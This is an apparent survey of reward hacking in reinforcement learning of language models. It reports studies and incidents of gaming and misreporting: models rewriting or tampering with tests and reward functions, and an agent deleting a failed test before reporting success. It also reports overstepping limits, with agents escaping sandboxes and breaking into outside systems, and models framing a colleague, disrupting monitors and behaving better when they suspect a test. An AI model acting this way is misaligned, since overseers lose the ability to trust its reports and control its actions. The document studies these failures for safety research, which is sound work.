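Panel grading is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only the model's own probabilities. They calculate it at each checkpoint in three steps:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives these responses, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it.
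3. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of response it would write if given the rubric. Those responses are a useful target because the panel gave even the untrained medical model 0.75 when the model was given the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it was not.

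The gap tracked the panel's reward in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped improving midway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked, while the verifier's reward kept rising. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit was modest in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini. Across three model sizes, the checkpoint chosen by the gap fell at most 0.13% short of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the one chosen by training reward.

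The gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because a model that had fully internalized a bad rubric would have a gap of zero.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such faults by asking the three panel judges to compare responses from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the medical model trained with the stronger verifier to the original model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had become worse.

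| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The composition of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Less than 9% was on criteria for being accurate or avoiding something. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they cannot list every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria it met slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer responses made more claims and therefore more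 false ones, although higher rubric scores were not associated with a higher error rate per claim.

However, the judges without a rubric were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, so different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributes it more to the weighted sum than to the missing criteria. After a Qwen3-4B model was trained on medical rubrics, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training reward. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the response makes the right decision for the patient. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model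 wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers identified the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Easy points could therefore offset the loss of the most important recommendation, much as format and brevity points can offset more important losses in a simpler composite reward.

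They next kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. Rewarding a group of criteria only when the response met all of them raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9. Asking the judge for one mark on the whole list raised it to 36.7. Limiting the length of responses raised it only to 27.1, so length alone was not the cause. The weighted sum therefore explains part of the damage, but replacing it recovered only 32% to 38% of the loss. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe could explain the rest, since grouping criteria cannot penalise a fault that none of them covers.

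*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores responses on a random subset of the criteria at each training step to reduce the reward from fixed templates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives judges known biases.

### Where these scorers help

For a medical conversation or an essay, removing the judge would often leave no reward for quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that hacking arises mainly because a reward cannot distinguish excellent responses from very good ones. They wrote rubrics to capture that difference and report much less hacking as a result. Stronger verifiers help too. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

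The effect of a weighted sum also depends on the subject. The weighted sums that harmed medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raised the 4B model's score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6. Two judges with no rubric preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98% of comparisons. The paper does not establish why, but suggests that the writing models may have worked new material into the text, while the medical models just added more.

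## When the correctness check itself can be fooled

Verifiers make mistakes, and a wrong answer that passes the correctness check earns the same reward as a right one. That reward is large, because correctness usually carries the most weight in a composite reward. Developers tend to treat correctness as the safe component, and several of the repairs described above rely on it. Kim and Yang's structure score, for example, became useful once a correct answer always outweighed it.

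### Rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones

A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect response that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Answer matchers, which compare a final answer with a known solution, mostly produce false negatives. A matcher that compares text may reject 0.5 because the answer key says 1/2. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one matcher had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. But another matcher accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

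Test suites for code more often err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can pass a handful of tests and still fail on inputs they omit. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

A policy can often avoid false negatives by changing how it presents its answers. One model started answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. False positives are more dangerous because training reinforces the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

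If errors occur at random, they mostly slow learning. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so right answers lead by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a checker accepts 10% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct answers still earn 0.8 more reward on average than incorrect ones, down from 1 with a perfect checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so tolerance for flipped rewards varies between models.

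The formula fails when a policy can trigger the checker's error. In an arithmetic experiment, a checker was modified to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Another trigger, which worked only half the time, was not exploited. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

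### How accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a minimal model of the growth. A policy can give three responses to a prompt: a correct one, a hack that also passes, and one that the verifier rejects. Training reinforces each accepted response in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. If p_G is the probability of the correct response and p_H that of the hack, then

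d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = (1 − p_G − p_H) × (p_H − p_G)

The hack therefore grows relative to the correct response whenever it is already more common. The table shows the solution for a policy that starts with slightly more hacks than correct responses.

| Response | At the start | When 90% pass | When 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 28% | 17% |
| Hack | 30% | 62% | 82% |
| Rejected | 50% | 10% | 1% |

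Correctness rises at first, because both accepted responses gain probability from the rejected one, and then falls as the hack replaces the correct response. If the starting probabilities of the hack and the correct response were swapped, the same training would end with 82% correct responses, because the accepted response that starts out more likely takes over.

In this model, learning slows as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. In a composite reward, the format and length terms then determine whether correct responses or hacks score higher, so a brevity term can keep favouring hacks if they are shorter.

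In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update that favours one response also affects others. Let g, h and n be the average directions in parameter space that make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Under idealised training with exact gradients and no false negatives, this share grows if and only if

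(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. It can be negative, which slows hacking. In simulations that began with two-thirds of responses accepted, correctness rose throughout when hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

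### A run in which correctness fell to 2%

In the main language-model experiment of *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. On test prompts, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the correctness rate fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. Hacks already made up 39% of responses before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment shows how fast an established exploit can spread but not how often one arises.

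The training logs could not have revealed the problem. The paper proves that if two definitions of correctness differ only on responses the verifier accepts, training produces the same record under both, because the rewards are the same. No monitor that uses only this record can be sure of detecting wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and no correction based on it can be sure of reducing them without also suppressing correct ones. A penalty for drifting from a reference model limits how far the policy moves but doesn't prevent it from moving towards hacks. Someone who understands the task can still recognise a copied hint, because they have information that the rewards lack.

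The paper's remedy gets this information by auditing some accepted responses for true correctness. It estimates the direction of parameter change that makes hacks more likely, removes the part that affects overall acceptance, and moves the model in the opposite direction. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2% and took about 293 audits per run. Auditing a random quarter of accepted responses reached 95.2% with about 72 audits. A simpler version that kept the whole direction ended with slightly higher correctness in both cases, but it improved more slowly at first when every accepted response was audited.

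Coverage mattered more when audits were confined to a fixed set. In simulations with a small neural network, many hacks remained at the end if the set contained only a small fraction of them, and broader coverage reduced them to nearly zero. Random audits can reach any accepted response, and counting each hack found in a 25% sample four times gives a noisy estimate that is right on average. Some hacks are never in a fixed set, so the correction reduces them only if they resemble the audited ones. The digit task was also an easy case for sparse audits because one trick, copying the hint, was available on every prompt.

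### What triggers hacking in Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the proxy and the true reward are both easy to calculate. The model receives some numbers and a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 22, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target, such as 3 × 5 + 7. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and the other the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A model can earn the proxy reward without the true reward by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The training reward combined the proxy with a format term.

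Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini cheated without being asked to. When reinforcement learning was applied after this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began hacking within 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90% of responses. Their true reward fell as they abandoned correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time.

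Some of the smaller models had seen too few examples. With 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time in all three cases, but it got there sooner when the share of hacks was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the demonstrations were hacks, and at roughly half when 10% or 20% were. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with 10% hacking demonstrations and also found that training on the proxy reward quickly taught the exploit.

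The demonstrations affected how the model hacked as well as how often. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Penalties for detected tampering also brought hacking below 20% while true reward kept improving. Even under the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25 and a failed honest attempt earned nothing, so the model still had an incentive to cheat on problems it couldn't solve.

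### Natural leaks in a real test suite

Countdown-Code gave its models an unusually convenient loophole, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested flaws that nobody had planted. MBPP, a common set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the extra tests, then scored both on new tasks with extra tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the margin for a meaningful difference before seeing the results.

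After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward, but on new tasks they were only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5. Both sets of models improved on their starting point by about 2 points, so the small gap does not mean training had failed.

False positives occurred but did not become more common. Among rewarded programs, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined all 2,821 failing programs and judged 48% to be wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. Counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the error count.

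Training had many opportunities to reinforce the errors. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so only incorrect programs received positive advantages. But the untrained models already made the same errors. On 9 of 11 tasks with persistent leaks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in the untrained models' accepted errors as in the trained models'. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests.

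Zhang could also predict the leaks before training by sampling 16 programs per task from the original model and calculating what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. On the tasks flagged as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

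Two other model families showed similar leaks. Neither showed growth in runs of 800 steps, but the test could rule out a modest rise in only one. The study also could not reliably detect a true gap of about 0.2 to 1.5 points on new tasks. Performance may have suffered more on new tasks with leaky tests. In the first family, models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on these tasks, but a second family showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

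### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

Even the extra tests were imperfect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which the true reward can be calculated exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the destination. The model must explain the decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision.

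Suppose two of ten features are enough to block a request, and no other minimal set exists. An explanation that cites only those two has a true score of 1. One that cites all ten has a true score of 0.33, because only a fifth of its citations are relevant. A "sufficiency" verifier gives both explanations full marks because it checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, using either the exact reward or one of seven kinds of faulty verifier. The table shows true scores on policies outside the training set, where the model scored 0.731 before training. Entries with two figures show the results of two runs.

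| Verifier used in training | Fault | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary citations | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Counts relevant citations but ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
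| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Uses a model to identify the citations | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall rewards led the model to pad its explanations. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, and late in training the model cited eight features when three were enough. With the outcome-only reward, the model instead learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every response gave the right decision and the rewards within a group tied.

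The outdated policy and coarse categories were harmless. GRPO-style training depends on which responses score higher than others, and both mostly preserved that order. Random noise that misread each of ten features 15% of the time did not, because it corrupted about 80% of responses. It did roughly as much damage as padding, although the model had not learned to exploit it. With a 5% misreading rate, the final score was 0.821, close to the lower of the two exact runs.

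For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated responses did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore claim only that overrating does more damage, not how much more. The sufficiency verifier reduced the true score in all ten replication runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Changes to the model's trainable capacity and numerical precision did not explain the smaller drop.

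They also trained on 14 real public policies and found no measurable damage. But the tasks were so easy that even the exact reward produced no signal in 85 of 150 steps, so this result is only weak evidence that the faulty verifiers are safe there. The favourable result for the LLM judge comes from a single run.

### What this implies for ordinary training runs

The planted flaws gave the model one exploit that worked on every prompt, such as copying the hint or rewriting the test, so each success made the next more likely. An accidental gap in the MBPP tests rewards a particular mistake on a particular task, and repeating that mistake on other tasks earns no reward. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the results, though the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and starting rates of hacking.

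If a developer trains a small model on short coding tasks and the model cannot edit the tests, tests that accept some wrong solutions will therefore probably inflate the training score more than they harm the model. The score is still a poor measure of progress, and stricter tests on new tasks give a better one.

A flaw that nobody planted can still give models a general way to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asked models to infer a rule from examples but checked only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Trained models listed the labels instead, and one did so on up to 74% of hard tasks. Isomorphic tests target this shortcut by checking whether a solution still works after superficial changes to the problem. The cheating in Countdown-Code's demonstrations was not planted either. It came from the ordinary practice of keeping a stronger model's solutions whenever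 they pass the same imperfect test that will later supply the reward.

Before training, developers can sample the starting model's accepted answers and check whether the wrong ones share a form that would also pass on other prompts. Fuzzing and budgeted audits make this search more systematic. Even with a low error rate, the check can be exploited if one of those errors is easy to repeat. Zhang's result doesn't rule out this problem for larger models or longer tasks, since it comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters that wrote short functions and had no access to the tests that graded them.

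## How learned exploits spread beyond the training task

A model that learns to rewrite a faulty test may have learned a trick specific to that test, or a general habit of searching for whatever satisfies a grader. If it learned only the trick, it should cheat only where the same flaw exists, and repairing the flaw should stop the cheating. If it learned the habit, it should find different exploits on tasks it never trained on, and its behaviour should change when the information it has about the grader changes. The two are hard to tell apart on the training task, so the Countdown-Code model that almost always rewrote its test could have learned either.

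According to a stronger version of the second hypothesis, practice at cheating also makes a model deceptive or destructive in situations unrelated to scores. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of some coding exploits, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the exploits worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not tell whether this depended on Anthropic's private models and training methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families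 in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Three exploits worked in their programming tasks. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report to read "passed". The models learned about these exploits in one of two ways, both taken from the original study. In the prompted version, the instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the exploits, and the later prompts did not mention them. The reward was a composite,

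R = 4 × tests passed + 1 × reasoning format

with credit for the tests only if the format was right. A well-formatted exploit earned 5 points, the same as an honest solution, and a well-formatted honest failure earned 1.

All four models learned to hack in most of the prompted runs, but only the two Olmo models did so in the document version. The table gives misalignment rates for some of the worst prompted runs and for every document run in which the model learned to hack.

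| Model and version | Average of six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 12.8%, 10.0% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 6.3%, 5.7% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

A single test, framing a colleague, accounts for more than four-fifths of the highest average. The control runs used the same training with the exploits disabled. In the document version, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control, but Olmo 7B's control also became more misaligned. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their model. Some of the misalignment in Olmo 32B may therefore have come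 from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

One unplanned finding suggests that both hypotheses could be right about different runs. Olmo 32B still learned to hack when training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem. Misalignment was lower in these runs than in runs without the penalty, where the model reasoned openly about the hack. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a hack the model does not reason about may be closer to a memorised routine, which would have little use on other tasks. A model that reasons its way to each hack is practising something it could apply more widely.

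The way the training prompt describes a hack can also affect what the model learns from it. In the prompted runs, every successful hack disobeyed the prompt. Inoculation prompting instead uses training prompts that ask for the hack. In an example from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating on test cases, with prompts that requested the cheating, did not learn to hack. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to follow an odd request, which gave it no reason to cheat when nobody asked.

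### Whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for the general habit more directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model usually behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions, because graders usually reward the intended behaviour. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two in three steps:

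1. They wrote two sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the same model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task that forces a choice between the two preferences, and compared their behaviour.

A model that follows the leadership should be more honest after the first set, and one that follows the grader should be more honest after the second. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

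They applied this method to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

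The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the belief that graders reward task completion did not make it less honest. The large change came from the belief that graders reward honesty. Worryingly, this implies that the late checkpoint's good behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about what would score well.

A second set of tests used trivial preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints followed the grader over users or developers more often as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply easier to influence.

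A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training in one kind of cheating made the model more responsive to graders, as the general-habit hypothesis predicts. However, this version was trained specifically to cheat, and the trend in the o3 run varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to a model and a kind of input. A model might respond to users' preferences in ordinary conversation and to a grader's only on tasks that resemble its training.

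Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding cases where the right goal leads to different behaviour. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's verdict in the new cases also earns full reward. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

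### Why varied training may favour the habit

A trick that works in one training environment gains nothing from the others, whereas a habit of asking what the grader wants could gain from all of them. A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that training spends N updates equally on D environments, that the trick and the habit earn the same extra reward, and that each update adds η to the logarithm of a strategy's relative probability. Suppose also that a fraction τ of what the habit gains in one environment carries over to every other. In any given environment, the trick and the habit both gain ηN/D from the updates made there, and the habit gains a further amount from the updates made elsewhere. Its advantage is

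change in log(p_habit / p_trick) = ητN(1 − 1/D)

If a habit starts out 1,000 times rarer than the trick, with η = 0.01, N = 1,000 and complete transfer (τ = 1), it stays 1,000 times rarer after training in one environment. With the same total amount of training across two environments, it ends up about 7 times rarer than the trick, and across ten, about 8 times more common.

The result depends heavily on transfer (τ). If τ is 0.5, the habit is still about 11 times rarer than the trick after training on ten environments, and if τ is zero, varying the environments gives the habit no advantage. The model also does not account for the fact that training can reinforce only behaviour the policy sometimes produces, so an extremely rare habit might never be reinforced.

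*Physics of RL* studies the same question in a toy model and predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The boundary between runs where reward-seeking dominates and runs where it does not is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires the same proportional increase in diversity to offset it. The o3 results fit the general idea, but they compare earlier and later points in one run and do not isolate the effect of diversity.

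### What developers report about their own training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a small exploit that spread during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model began addressing remarks to a reviewer in its answers and code comments, even when the task had not mentioned one. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did include a reviewer. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that had learned neither behaviour.

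By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use.

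Later in the year, Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic told Axios it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run. These measures contain a misbehaving model but do not correct the rewards that may have taught it to misbehave.

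To study how flawed training environments can affect a model, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. In the cybersecurity simulations, it misbehaved more than it had before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

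This is strong evidence that hacking can spread well beyond the original exploits, and the comparison with the model's earlier state makes the training a likely cause. But all 80 environments were hackable, while Anthropic flagged little more than a tenth of its production mix. A few flawed environments among many sound ones may therefore have a much smaller effect. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce both hacking and reward-seeking.

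Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training had contributed to the real incidents, but its later investigation found only limited support for this. Its assessment of four incidents found recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which Claude misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Biased reasoning also appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercises they had been given. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

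OpenAI has had similar trouble. In July 2026, a group of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that both companies have pointed to their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem.

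### How often current models cheat

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their competitors in tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

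The table combines four results from Gray Swan's own page with four that InternetUA reports.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
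| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

An average over scenarios can hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

Other tests give quite different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that require several tool calls, with opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the evaluation functions. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. These rates depend on the setting as well as the model, because a model can tamper with a scorer only if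 its tools give it access to one.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both models. The experiments were tentative and took only a few days, and the added line was an unusually blunt hint. But if models behave better when they suspect a test, published rates could understate how often they cheat elsewhere.

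Tests can also overstate how far exploits spread. They often resemble the model's training environments, with a score to earn and an obvious shortcut, and a model that cheats in them may behave well in ordinary work. Anthropic judged the behaviour in its incidents unlikely to arise when nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent that was converting a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had finished. The sessions show that such behaviour occurs outside evaluations, but they cannot show whether the agents learned it from exploits in training.

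## Out-of-distribution tests and what they can show

An out-of-distribution test evaluates a trained model on tasks, wordings or domains that differ from its training data. Developers need such tests because reward can rise when a model memorises answers, learns the layout its scorer expects, finds an exploit or learns to reason better. Changing one feature of the test rules out some of these explanations but not others.

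### Four kinds of shift

The table uses a model trained on school algebra as an example.

| Change to the test | Example | What a surviving gain rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items of the same task | Newly written algebra problems | Memorised answers |
| The same item, reworded or relabelled | The same equation in a new story | Dependence on particular phrases or names |
| A new domain | Physics problems | Tricks that work only in algebra |
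| A harder level | Ten steps instead of three | Guesses and templates that work only on short problems |

Small changes to a test item can miss what larger ones reveal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known mathematics problems, but stopped using its usual method of writing out Python code when they changed the story around the numbers. Testers can also reword the answers, which removed 43% of a step scorer's gain in the earlier test.

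Testing a model in a new domain gives weaker evidence, because a real gain may be narrow, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was. Testing it on harder levels is more informative when guessing is very unlikely to succeed, as in the logic puzzles with eight characters.

A trained model may score lower on out-of-distribution problems because they are harder, so testers should compare its gains over the original model rather than its raw scores. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on familiar problems and from 35% to 50% on new ones. The trained model scores 20 points lower on the new problems, but its gain there is 15 points, compared with 10 on the familiar ones.

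### Renaming the trains

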